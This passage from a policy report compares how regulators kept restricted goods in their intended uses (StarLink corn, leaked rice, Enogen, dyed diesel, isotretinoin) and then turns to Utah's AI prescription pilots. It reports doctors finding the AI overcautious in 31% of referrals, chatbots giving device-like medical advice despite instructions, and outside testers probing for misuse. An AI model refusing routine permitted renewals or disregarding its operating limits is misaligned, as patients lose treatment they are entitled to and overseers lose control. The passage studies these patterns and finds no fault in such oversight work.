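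Aventis also tried to make the leaked corn legal. In October 2000 it asked EPA to permit Cry9C in food for four years, long enough for the StarLink already in circulation to clear the food supply. In April 2001 it proposed a limit of 20 parts per billion in corn delivered to dry mills, roughly the smallest amount the strips could detect. EPA's scientific advisers said they could not identify a safe level. In July 2001 EPA concluded that the evidence did not support setting one, so removing the protein from the food supply remained the only way to comply with the law.

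### Four million tests

Aventis, and later a successor company set up to manage the clean-up, gave mills and grain elevators free test strips. By 2007, more than 400 sites had run over 4 million tests on more than 4 billion bushels of corn and sent the lots that tested positive to feed or industrial use.

In the spring and summer of 2001, about 9.5% of the corn tested positive for StarLink's Cry9C protein. That share fell to 0.04% in the year to August 2005 and 0.01% in the year to September 2006. EPA's estimate of high-end exposure, the amount that 99.9% of Americans would stay below, fell from 57 micrograms of Cry9C a day in 2000 to about 0.007 in 2006.

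Exposure did fall, but part of that 8,000-fold difference comes from a change of method. In 2000 EPA calculated an upper limit, using cautious assumptions about how the corn was mixed, and its advisers thought the result was considerably too high. Exponent, a consultancy working for the clean-up company, produced the 2006 figure by combining test results with surveys of what people eat. EPA accepted that the methods differed but attributed most of the decline to the removal of StarLink. The share of positive tests fell about 950-fold under a broadly consistent method, which supports EPA's view.

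StarLink declined in the food supply partly because contaminated lots were diverted, but also because farmers harvested no StarLink crop after 2000, seed companies tested their stocks, and people and animals ate the old grain. EPA predicted in 2001 that the protein would be essentially gone from grain in two to three years and from finished food in four to five. If farmers had kept planting StarLink, mills would have had to keep removing it indefinitely.

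As StarLink became rare, positive results became harder to trust. A government laboratory retested 56 samples that had come up positive in the field, and 42 were negative on a new strip. Not all 42 field results were simple mistakes, because the laboratory ran a more sensitive plate test, which measures the amount of protein, on 23 of those samples and found traces in 17. GIPSA, USDA's grain inspection agency, listed a version of the plate test that could detect one StarLink kernel in 10,000. But plate tests could also give false positives. When USDA scientists ran one on corn that breeders had stored since the 1970s and early 1980s, before StarLink existed, 16 of 155 kernels came up positive. GIPSA retested seed from the same lots and found nothing. EPA considered faulty materials, similar proteins and natural soil bacteria as explanations, but could not settle on one.

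By 2006 the testing was achieving very little. Exponent estimated that if mills had stopped diverting positive lots, high-end exposure would have risen by about 2.5%, from 0.00729 to 0.00747 micrograms a day. EPA (2007) reported that 99.99% of more than 412 million bushels had tested negative in 2006, and it proposed that the FDA drop its advice that mills test for Cry9C. The FDA received five comments, all from trade associations and all in favour. It withdrew the guidance on April 25, 2008, the day EPA (2008) announced the final version of its analysis, although corn containing Cry9C was still illegal in food.

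### What the leak cost

Most of the published cost figures are early estimates by people with different interests, and some overlap, so adding them does not give a reliable total.

| Item | Figure | Who paid or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the 2000 crop from growers | About $68 million, estimated in October 2000 | Aventis, through USDA |
| Tracing and buying back 9 million bushels that had left farms | About $100 million, estimated in October 2000 | Aventis |
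| Buying contaminated seed | $15 million to $20 million, announced in March 2001 | USDA |
| Compensation for lost restaurant sales | $60 million, agreed in June 2001 | Taco Bell's parent company, to its franchises |
| Forecast US corn exports | Down from 2.175 billion to 2 billion bushels by March 2001 | Growers and exporters |

Aventis also signed agreements with 17 states to repay farmers and elevators for finding, sorting and shipping StarLink. Missouri's lawsuit sought fines of up to $1,000 per violation and compensation for further losses. The press described the company's potential liabilities as "enormous". In November 2000 its parent announced plans to dispose of the crop business, saying it wanted to concentrate on medicines.

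The leak also hurt businesses that had never handled StarLink. Taco Bell franchises lost sales, although their restaurants used a different supplier from the one that made the supermarket shells and financial analysts had expected customers not to care. Export forecasts fell by 175 million bushels, worth about $260 million at the roughly $1.50 a bushel implied by the buy-back estimate. But StarLink was only part of the reason for weak exports, and farmers could sell some of that corn at home. The forecasts also do not show how much the leak lowered the price of corn.

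These sums are far larger than what StarLink earned. But the prospect of a large bill deters a company only if its managers expect a leak and expect to be blamed for it, and StarLink's developers had counted on getting full approval before that happened.

### The evidence on health

EPA's advisers found a "medium likelihood" that Cry9C was a potential allergen, based on its chemical properties alone. Based on how much of it people were eating, they saw a low probability that it would cause allergies in the population. Accounts of StarLink often quote only one of these findings.

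EPA later compared people's exposure with the smallest doses known to set off reactions in people already allergic to foods such as peanuts, milk and eggs. Those doses run from about 10 to 100 micrograms a meal. The 2006 estimate of exposure to Cry9C is more than a thousand times below that range. The 2000 estimate, 57 micrograms a day, falls within it but was probably too high. The comparison is rough, because an allergenic food contains several proteins and nobody knows what dose of Cry9C would matter. Even so, regulators could offer much stronger reassurance in 2007 than when the corn was found.

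After the recalls, people began reporting illnesses to the FDA, which asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to investigate. CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001) covers reports about 51 people who fell ill after eating food that contained corn. In 28 of them, the symptoms and timing fitted an allergic reaction. CDC interviewed 24 of the 28. Nineteen of those interviewed had sought medical care, two had been hospitalized, and 17 gave blood samples.

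The FDA then developed a blood test for antibodies to Cry9C of the type that causes immediate allergic reactions. The CDC sent the FDA coded samples from the 17 people, from six people with multiple allergies and from 21 people who had given blood before farmers grew StarLink. None of the samples reacted to Cry9C. The same method did detect antibodies in people with known allergies to cats, grass and peanuts, and a university laboratory obtained similar results. Government tests also found no StarLink in 10 of 11 food samples collected from people who had complained.

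This is good evidence, though not proof, that Cry9C did not cause those 17 illnesses. The FDA had no blood from a person known to be allergic to Cry9C, so it had to use blood from goats immunised against the protein to confirm that its test worked. Some people also have food allergies without detectable antibodies of this kind. CDC said it could not completely rule out a link. In July 2001, a Florida optometrist told EPA's advisers that he was allergic to StarLink despite testing negative. Some of the advisers asked why the government had not contacted doctors around the country to find more cases, and federal officials answered that they had lacked the money.

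Seventeen volunteers were also too few to reveal an uncommon allergy in the wider population. EPA acknowledged that voluntary reports are best at revealing strong allergens that affect many people. By 2007, it had received no reliable report of a reaction to Cry9C, so it is unlikely that many reactions went undetected. *Clinical and laboratory investigation of allergy to genetically modified foods*, a medical review, fairly summarizes the evidence: allergic reactions "were not confirmed, but tools for postmarket assessment were limited".

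### Gaps in oversight after sale

In 2003 Taylor and Tick asked whether US agencies were ready for another case like StarLink. They interviewed more than 30 people from companies, farming, campaign groups and government, and found that the agencies had put most of their effort into deciding what could go on sale and little into checking what happened afterwards.

USDA and EPA had different gaps in their oversight. USDA oversaw more than 1,000 field trials of engineered crops a year and had about $4 million for all its work on them. The agency usually stopped regulating a crop after trials once it had cleared it, and its rules gave it no power to attach conditions or require monitoring. EPA still relied on companies to enforce its conditions, as it had with StarLink, and had set no standard for how much compliance was enough. The national compliance rate for insect refuges was 80%, but Taylor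 and Tick estimated that regional rates ranged from 62% to 82%.

The FDA could not order a recall or demand to see a food company's records. The StarLink recalls were voluntary, and the companies acted quickly largely to protect their brands. The agency did not do routine checks because it judged the engineered foods on sale to be safe and had more pressing uses for its money. Even with more money, it would have had difficulty doing them, because it lacked test methods for many engineered traits and would have needed a great many samples to find rare violations.

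Taylor and Tick found no documented harm to health or the environment from the products on sale. They credited the agencies with a substantial ability to respond once a problem was discovered, and did not conclude that the system had failed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, thought this far too mild and replied that the system had been "extremely lucky" to catch StarLink and a second leak in 2002, when experimental corn designed to produce a pig vaccine got into soybeans.

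The two leaks support a narrower criticism, that luck mattered most where no agency was responsible for looking. USDA inspected field trials, and government inspectors found the vaccine corn before the soybeans reached the food supply. Nobody in government was inspecting feed corn, and StarLink reached shops.

Food companies and public health researchers both wanted test methods to be mandatory. In *Starlink Corn*, Bucchini and Goldman (2002) called for a requirement to develop valid tests so that regulators could enforce limits and monitor products on sale. In March 2003, the Grocery Manufacturers of America asked the FDA to require a test method before any new engineered crop was released (*FDA urged to require testing methods for biotech crops*, Food Engineering, 2003). Such a rule would have let the FDA check the taco shells at once, but it would not have led anyone to test them in the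 first place.

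## Later engineered crops and dyed diesel fuel

EPA granted no more split approvals after StarLink, so no later American crop repeats that case exactly. But companies and governments have had to keep other restricted goods within their intended uses, including crops from field trials, a corn that can ruin tortillas, and diesel fuel sold free of road tax.

The record for crops is mixed. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists six known releases of regulated engineered crops into food, animal feed, or crops meant for either between 2000 and 2008, including StarLink. GAO found no evidence that any of the six harmed people or animals. Outside parties discovered four through testing, a developer found one in its own tests, and government inspectors found one.

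### ProdiGene's vaccine corn (2002)

The release that inspectors found involved ProdiGene, a Texas biotechnology company that grew corn containing a protein for use in a pig vaccine. Field-trial permits from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA branch that regulates engineered plants, let ProdiGene grow the corn in isolated plots. No agency had approved the corn for food or feed, and unlike StarLink, it had no lawful market.

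The trouble came from kernels left behind at harvest, which can sprout the next year as "volunteers". In 2002, soybeans were growing on two of ProdiGene's old test sites. At the first, in Iowa, inspectors found volunteers with tassels, which shed pollen. The company had failed to report them within 24 hours, according to APHIS's *Noncompliance History*. Regulators ordered 155 acres of surrounding corn destroyed, according to BioCentury's *More pharming violations reported* (2002).

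At the second site, in Nebraska, inspectors told the company to remove the volunteer corn before the soybean harvest. The harvest went ahead with the corn still standing, and the beans went to a grain elevator, where they mixed with 500,000 bushels of other soybeans. USDA stopped the beans from leaving and destroyed them all. Just Food's *ProdiGene fined over contamination incident* valued them at $2.7 million.

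ProdiGene paid a $250,000 penalty, reimbursed the government for the soybeans and the clean-up, and agreed to a $1 million bond. USDA (2002) presented the case as an example of its safeguards working, which is only partly right. The inspectors found the plants in time, but their order did not get the corn out of the field, and a second intervention at the elevator kept it out of food.

In 2004 inspectors found more ProdiGene plants growing from leftover seed, some of them in a nearby sorghum field. They also found that someone had baled oats from the edge of the plot for animal feed. In a 2007 settlement the company agreed never again to apply to grow engineered plants. USDA could watch such trials closely because it concentrated its effort on them. Its policy called for up to seven inspections of each pharmaceutical or industrial crop trial, while it inspected only about a third of the trials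 in its least strict category.

### LibertyLink rice LL601 (2006)

LL601 was a rice engineered to survive the herbicide Liberty. Aventis CropScience, which had sold StarLink, began testing it in December 1998, according to a legal note from the University of Illinois's farmdoc. Aventis never applied to sell LL601, although it obtained approval for two nearly identical rices. LL601 therefore had permission only for field trials. Bayer later bought Aventis CropScience.

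In January 2006 Riceland, an Arkansas rice cooperative, found traces of engineered DNA in rice. In July Bayer told USDA that LL601, an engineered rice, was in Cheniere, an ordinary long-grain rice. The two had last grown at the same research station in 2001, so the leak had gone unnoticed for about five years.

*USDA concludes genetically engineered rice investigation* reported that USDA spent more than 8,500 staff hours on its investigation and visited more than 45 locations. USDA established that the station, in Crowley, Louisiana, had grown Cheniere and rice containing LL601 in the same seasons. The plots were 210 feet apart in 1999, 3,000 feet in 2000 and 165 feet in 2001, according to a summary by the Korean research institute KREI. But nobody had kept Cheniere seed from those years, so investigators could not tell whether pollen had crossed between the plots or someone had mixed the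 seed. USDA took no action against Bayer because it lacked evidence. Its statement, carried by SeedQuest, said that APHIS was considering retention requirements.

On November 24, 2006, USDA deregulated LL601 because it closely resembled a rice that the agency had already cleared. This made the leaked rice legal to grow in the United States, much as Aventis had hoped to make StarLink legal in food. Foreign governments had not approved the rice. Japan banned American long-grain rice, and new European testing rules effectively ended sales to Europe, which had bought up to 10% of US long-grain exports. Greenpeace, which campaigns against engineered crops, published an estimate that this leak and a second one, involving a similar Bayer rice, cost $741 million to $1.285 billion worldwide. Rice producers from five states sued Bayer, and in 2008 one of their lawyers expected them to seek about $1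 billion.

Such delays can last longer than five years. In 2014, engineered wheat turned up at a Montana research centre where Monsanto's trials had ended in 2003. APHIS sent warning letters to Monsanto and the university.

### Enogen corn (from 2011)

Enogen corn is legal in food, but food companies still want to keep it out. Syngenta engineered the corn to make alpha-amylase, an enzyme that turns starch into sugar. Ethanol plants need this enzyme and would otherwise add it as a liquid. In production tests at a Kansas plant, Enogen raised ethanol output and cut natural gas use by 8% each, according to Vinachem's *Syngenta corn increases ethanol yield, reduces natural gas use*. Syngenta announced on February 11, 2011, that USDA had fully deregulated the corn.

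In a tortilla factory the same reaction ruins the product. The enzyme survives heat and works best at about the temperatures used to cook corn. EnviroLogix's *Case Study*, from a company that sells tests for Enogen, lists soupy grits, crumbly cornbread and sticky tortillas among the results. World Grain's *Millers fear StarLink sequel in corn amylase* shows that the milling industry objected before approval because of the corn's effects on processing and did not consider the corn unsafe.

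Segregation of Enogen therefore rests on private contracts. Ethanol plants buy the corn directly from nearby growers. Plymouth Energy in Iowa began doing so after a trial in 2013 (Tierney 2015, *New Corn Traits Yield Homegrown Enzymes*). Growers earn a premium over ordinary corn, which they lose if they take Enogen to the wrong elevator. StarLink growers had no such incentive to comply until the buy-back. Enogen growers must also follow a stewardship protocol, and Syngenta developed a purple tracer that lets them see whether the grain has stayed separate.

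A premium doesn't keep pollen out of neighboring fields, however. Syngenta recommended a 30-foot buffer between Enogen and other corn, while EPA had required 660 feet around StarLink. In Non-GMO Report's *Is ethanol GM corn a disaster waiting to happen?*, the grain merchant Clarkson called 30 feet inadequate and said he would want at least half a mile. He has an interest in wide buffers because he sells to buyers who avoid engineered corn, but a case in Nebraska supports his criticism. Jeremy Rau, who grows white corn for food, told Brownfield Ag News that pollen from an Enogen field across the road had caused positive tests up to 120 rows into his crop. That is 300 feet at the usual 30-inch spacing. Rau harvested the affected rows separately and fed them to cattle. His buyer accepted no Enogen, so he lost his own premium on that corn, though the Enogen grower could still collect one.

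Some Enogen has reached mills. Derek Rovey, a Nebraska grain dealer, said that strip tests had found it in white corn from several of his growers and that flour made from his company's corn had tested positive (Roseboro (2017), in *GMO-ethanol corn contamination raises concerns about another “StarLink” disaster*). EnviroLogix says the enzyme caused one of its largest customers "significant masa flour quality incidents". Several people also suspected Enogen when Californians complained of bad masa, but the link was never confirmed. Most of these accounts come from people who sell non-engineered corn or tests, and none gives a rate of leakage, but they do show that the contracts have not kept all Enogen out of food corn.

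The amounts that matter are very small. The North American Millers' Association said that one Enogen kernel in 10,000 could spoil food corn. Clarkson gave the same figure, 0.01%, for the grits used in corn flakes, and 0.25% for tortillas and tortilla chips. By the sampling formula that the FDA used for StarLink, a mill that wants a 99% chance of catching a lot at the tortilla threshold must test about 1,840 kernels. At the corn flake threshold the number is

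n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 46,050,

or roughly 13 kilograms of corn from every load, with a test sensitive enough to pick out a single kernel.

Enogen has also spread beyond ethanol. By 2021 Syngenta was promoting it for dairy feed, according to a page by its competitor Bayer, *Dual Purpose Corn Products vs. Enogen® Corn* (2021). As more farms grow it for more buyers, more neighbours will be in Rau's position.

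### Dyed diesel: a marker that anyone can see

Americans pay tax on diesel for highway driving but not on diesel for farm machinery, construction equipment or heating. The fuel can be identical, so a trucker or dealer could once buy untaxed diesel and use or sell it for the road with little risk. In October 1993 the government began requiring dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution, and from January 1994 federal tax rules required the dye to be red.

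An inspector can draw a little fuel from a truck's tank through a clear tube and check its colour, though a laboratory may have to confirm the dye if the case goes to court. Any trace of red counts as a federal violation under the rules set out in *Dyed Diesel Fuel Fraud Detection and Enforcement Best Practices* (2022), a guide from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle officials. The penalty is $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is greater, plus the unpaid tax, and it rises for repeat offences. Refusing an inspection can also cost $1,000.

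The dye had a large effect. In *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (2008), Marion and Muehlegger found that diesel sales rose 26% after dyeing began, while sales of heating oil, an untaxed fuel that works just as well in diesel engines, fell by a similar amount. If the total amount of fuel used on roads stayed the same and the dye ended all evasion, about a fifth of road diesel had previously escaped tax (0.26 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 21%).

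Other patterns in the data point to tax evasion. Sales rose more in states with higher taxes and in states where audits were probably more expensive. Heating oil sales also responded less to temperature before dyeing than after, which makes sense if trucks were burning much of the "heating oil". Marion and Muehlegger estimated that a 10% increase in the tax rate brought in about 6% more revenue before dyeing and would have brought in 8.5% more if nobody had evaded the tax.

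Government estimates of the gain are smaller. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) reported that federal diesel tax collections rose by about $1.2 billion, or 22.5%, in 1994, not counting an increase in the tax rate. The Treasury attributed $600 million to $700 million of this to better compliance, or 11% to 13% of the previous year's collections. Even that may overstate the dye's effect. *Revenue Impact of Diesel Fuel Dyeing*, a Federal Highway Administration summary, notes that the same law moved tax collection from distributors to fuel terminals, where there are fewer firms to monitor.

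### The evasion that remained

Some evaders changed their methods. The Marion and Muehlegger working paper found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which were not dyed, rose after the change. Work Truck describes other schemes to remove the dye chemically or keep it out of the fuel, and reports that a Denver man convicted in 2004 had pocketed $14 million in taxes by reselling untaxed diesel. Truckers also owe state fuel taxes based on the miles they drive in each state, and a later Marion and Muehlegger paper suggests that many understate the gallons they use. Dye cannot reveal this, because the fuel in the tank is legal.

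Roadside checks find few violations. Between 2015 and 2020, the jurisdictions that reported figures inspected 591,754 vehicles and found 2,009 violations, about one in 300. The rate was 1% to 2% in federal data from 2008 and about 1.5% in the first months of a new Idaho programme in 2021. At a combined tax of 62 cents a gallon on 44 billion gallons a year, governments would lose roughly $270 million to $550 million a year if the violation rate were 1% to 2%, in line with the federal tax agency's estimate of several hundred million.

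The low rate is surprising because the expected fine is tiny compared with the savings. A driver who fills up with 100 gallons of dyed fuel saves about $62. The 44 billion gallons used on highways in 2019 amount to 440 million such fills, and the reporting jurisdictions made 89,642 inspections that year, or one for every 4,900 fills. With a $1,000 penalty, the expected fine is about 20 cents per fill, and ten times as many inspections would raise it only to about $2.

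Part of the explanation may be that dye lingers in a tank, so one inspection can reveal earlier fills. Retailers are also generally liable for the tax if they sell dyed fuel for road use, which gives them a reason to refuse. Inspectors may also miss many of the cheats, who can avoid weigh stations. Cheating responds to circumstances. The Illinois Department of Revenue's *High Fuel Prices Prompt Tax Evasion Attempts* (2008) reported that agents caught 46 trucks in 2006 and 117 in the first eight months of 2008, as fuel prices rose sharply, though the state had also increased its checks.

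In October 2026 the federal government stopped enforcing the limit. After an executive order on emergency diesel tax relief, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced it would impose no penalties for highway use of dyed diesel from October 1 to December 31. According to Energy Marketers of America's *IRS Announces Temporary Penalty Relief for Highway Use of Dyed Diesel Fuel* (2026), the agency also reassigned its fuel inspectors and told sellers they did not have to find out how customers would use the fuel. The announcement did not cancel the tax, but according to Harris's *PA Law Remains Unchanged Under October 21 IRS Dyed Diesel Guidance* (2026), guidance issued a week later excused taxpayers from filing a return or keeping records solely because of it.

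Not all states followed. Ohio waived its own penalties (Rowley (2026), in *Ohio suspends dyed-diesel enforcement on highways through end of year*), but Pennsylvania did not change its law. Some dyed diesel also contains more sulphur than EPA allows in road fuel. DaSilva (2026), in *Even The Fuel Industry Thinks Trump's Dyed Diesel Plan Won't Work*, pointed out that this fuel would stay off limits unless EPA changed its position in writing. The dye has not changed, but federal inspectors are not looking for it on the road during these three months.

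### Why dyed diesel leaked less

| | Visible marker | Who gains from compliance | Tolerable leakage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProdiGene corn | None added, though corn stands out among soybeans | The company, which kept its permits | None | $250,000 plus the cost of the soybeans, and later a ban |
| LL601 rice | None | Rice exporters and, indirectly, the developer | None in Japan or Europe; traces legal in the US from November 2006 | No federal penalty, but large private claims |
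| Enogen corn | Purple tracer in the grain | Growers, through the premium, and food mills | 0.01% to 0.25%, depending on the food | Loss of the premium, and possible lawsuits |
| Dyed diesel | Red dye | Governments and honest truckers | A few percent | $1,000 or $10 a gallon, suspended in late 2026 |

Diesel users have the strongest motive to cheat of anyone in the table, yet the dyed diesel limit is the only one of the four with good evidence of a large and lasting improvement. The marker accounts for much of the difference, because an inspector can check for it without records from the driver or help from the refinery. Finding LL601 required a DNA test on rice that looked normal, and USDA relied on developers to supply the test methods voluntarily. An AI model inside another company's product is more like the rice, since an outsider may struggle even to identify the model.

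Governments also earn money by enforcing the diesel limit. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that audits and prosecutions for fuel tax evasion brought in $10 to $20 for every dollar spent. No agency earned anything by looking for stray rice. An agency that policed the uses of AI models would probably have to justify its budget on other grounds.

The diesel scheme also had an easier target. Each illegal gallon costs the public about 62 cents, so if 1% of the fuel leaks, the government loses about 1% of the tax. With Enogen, a 1% leak would be a hundred times the level that spoils corn flakes. Whether a given rate of leakage is acceptable therefore depends on the product.

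Fines mattered less than the losses that followed a leak. ProdiGene's penalty was less than a tenth of the value of the soybeans, and Bayer faced claims of about $1 billion over rice for which USDA never penalised it. Regulators have had more success using fines to encourage disclosure. In 2004 Syngenta told EPA that it had mislabelled some seed and sold an unregistered corn, Bt10, which farmers may have planted on up to 37,000 acres over four years. EPA reduced a penalty of more than $6 million to $1.5 million, partly because the company had come forward. Bt10 made the same insecticidal protein as a corn that Syngenta was allowed to sell, so an inspector who tested only for the protein would have found nothing wrong.

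## Medicine: off-label drugs and an AI limited to a few prescriptions

The FDA approves a medicine for stated conditions, and the maker may promote it only for those. Doctors may still prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label prescribing. A press release from Dartmouth (2006) gives some typical reasons: the patient is sensitive to the usual drug, takes something that interacts with it, or has not improved on any approved treatment. American drug law therefore limits what the seller may claim and lets licensed doctors decide how to use the drug.

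### How much prescribing is off-label

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) compared the diagnoses that American doctors recorded in 2001 with the approved uses of 160 drugs. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 21% of 725 million prescriptions were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. That is about 111 million prescriptions, or 15% of the total. Only 4% of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support.

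Tewodros Eguale and colleagues at McGill University later had better data, because the Quebec doctors they studied electronically recorded a reason for each prescription. They reported in 2016 that about 12% of prescriptions were off-label, and that roughly four in five of those lacked strong evidence. Patients had adverse drug events 44% more often with off-label use than with approved use. When strong evidence supported an off-label use, however, the rate was about the same as for approved uses.

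The amount of off-label prescribing is a poor measure of the harm it causes, because some off-label prescriptions are the best treatment available. The maker of an old, cheap drug has little reason to pay for the trials needed to add such a use to its label. A ban would stop good off-label prescriptions as well as bad ones. The current system relies on doctors to tell them apart, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may not consult a doctor.

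### Isotretinoin and the closed channel

The FDA also restricts the distribution of a few dangerous drugs. Isotretinoin (once sold as Accutane), a pill for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. iPLEDGE, a programme that began in 2006, requires the prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient to enrol. Under its original rules, patients who could become pregnant took a pregnancy test every month and agreed to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex. The pharmacist could not hand over the next month's pills until the system authorised it.

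iPLEDGE is far stricter than anything EPA required for StarLink, yet patients still became pregnant. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, found about 2.7 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under iPLEDGE and 3.1 under the looser programme it replaced, a difference that could be due to chance. Nationally, reports to the FDA of pregnancies during treatment peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 a year between 2011 and 2017. Changes in reporting or in the number of patients could explain part of the fall.

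iPLEDGE can confirm that a patient took a test, but it cannot observe what she does at home, and contraception sometimes fails. It also makes treatment depend on a central computer system. When the programme moved to a new website in December 2021, many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not get in, and some patients had to interrupt their treatment.

### Medical devices and general chatbots

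US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges this intent largely from what the maker says about the product, much as the EU AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose. Under a rule the FDA revised in 2021, a device does not gain a new intended use just because its maker knows that health professionals use it in some other way.

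The rule suits a scanner or a program that reads mammograms, because these products do only a few things. A general chatbot can discuss a rash, a drug dose or chest pain even if its supplier never offers it as a medical product. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records but said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether the general models GPT-4 and Llama 3 would give only the kind of advice that software can give without counting as a medical device. The researchers included the FDA's criteria in their instructions, but both models still readily gave device-like advice, particularly in emergencies. Both models are now old, but newer models have more medical skill, which makes such advice more useful and doesn't make it less likely.

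In a trial first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well the public uses such tools. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. A regulator that tested only the models would have missed most of these failures.

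The FDA has moved towards lighter regulation. Congress had already exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software, for example by tolerating some tools that offer only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, so the FDA can still act against a chatbot that does so if the agency concludes that the maker intends a medical use.

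### Utah's two prescribing systems

Utah has tried a narrower kind of permission. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a company and the agency that regulates it to relax a state rule for a limited test. Each agreement must state how far the test can go, which rule is relaxed and what the company must report, according to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*. The first term can last at most 12 months.

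The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the prescription renewal service went live in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks a national prescription network for anything more recent. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor.

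Nolla Health's system goes further because it can start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah approved the system in October 2026 and that prices for patients start at $4.99 a month. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical questions to assess acne, then chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

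| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| May issue | Renewals of listed drugs, originally 192 | New prescriptions and refills for topical acne treatments |
| May not issue | Controlled substances, new prescriptions or changes of dose | Oral medicines, including isotretinoin |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients under the original terms | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily reviews, in a stage covering 500 patients |
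| Later checks | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

The Nolla stages in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter stages for pilots of this type. Two doctors must independently approve each early prescription. The system can advance only if, across hundreds of cases, it agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and misses none of its mandatory stops. Weekly reviews follow, then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

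Nolla's system must also turn away or refer certain patients, including anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with severe acne. Isotretinoin, the drug that needs a closed channel, mainly treats severe acne, so Utah has kept the AI away from both the drug and the patients most likely to need it.

### Why a list of drugs is easier to enforce than a list of questions

Before the software can send a prescription, it must fill in fixed fields for the drug, strength and quantity. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether the drug is on the approved list without having to interpret the conversation. If a patient persuades the AI to recommend oxycodone, an addictive painkiller, the code blocks the order to the pharmacy because oxycodone is not on the list.

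Utah's experience supports this. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said hard stops prevented the system from issuing controlled substances, so the limit on prescriptions held even if the conversation went wrong.

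The pharmacy is a second checkpoint. Doctronic must mark each renewal as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can send it to one of the company's doctors. Each order also leaves a record outside the conversation, which an auditor can check for unlisted drugs.

A limit on questions has no equivalent checkpoint. People can ask how to stop taking an antidepressant in many ways, and a filter has to interpret each one. If a filter blocks 99.9% of forbidden questions and users ask 100,000 of them, the AI will still answer about 100, and nobody can withdraw an answer once the user has read it.

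Besides renewing prescriptions, Doctronic runs a free, anonymous health chatbot, which the company said had handled more than 14 million chats. The agreement covers only the renewals and explicitly excludes the company's other services. Utah therefore checks closely which pills the AI can renew, but the chatbot can discuss the same pills under ordinary law.

### What the list leaves open

Limiting an AI to a list of drugs does not ensure that a drug suits the patient. Someone could lie about being pregnant, submit another person's photograph or give the medicine to a friend. Identity checks make some of this harder, but the software still relies on many of the patient's answers. In Drug Topics (2026), a critic pointed out that Doctronic's AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can.

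The list also does not limit the AI to FDA-approved uses. It pairs metformin with diabetes and with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition, although the FDA has approved the drug only for diabetes. The clause that enforces the list forbids renewing unlisted medicines but does not mention unlisted diagnoses. Renewing an off-label prescription is sensible if a doctor chose metformin for a good reason, since refusing could interrupt treatment that works. But the AI can also renew an off-label prescription that has little evidence behind it.

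Utah has since corrected the list by removing butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Removing a drug from a list is quick and leaves no doubt about what the system may renew.

### Results from the first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it.

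The 97% figure comes from a lenient measure, which counted a renewal as appropriate even if the first doctor had doubts. On the stricter measure, a doctor questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, or about 6.5% of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate risks at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

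Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it sent them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Tuning the system to approve more would leave the list of drugs unchanged but could alter which patients receive them, so an auditor who checked only drug names would miss the change.

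Early reviews may also miss rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and a reviewing doctor always recognises the mistake. The chance of seeing at least one among the first 250 renewals is

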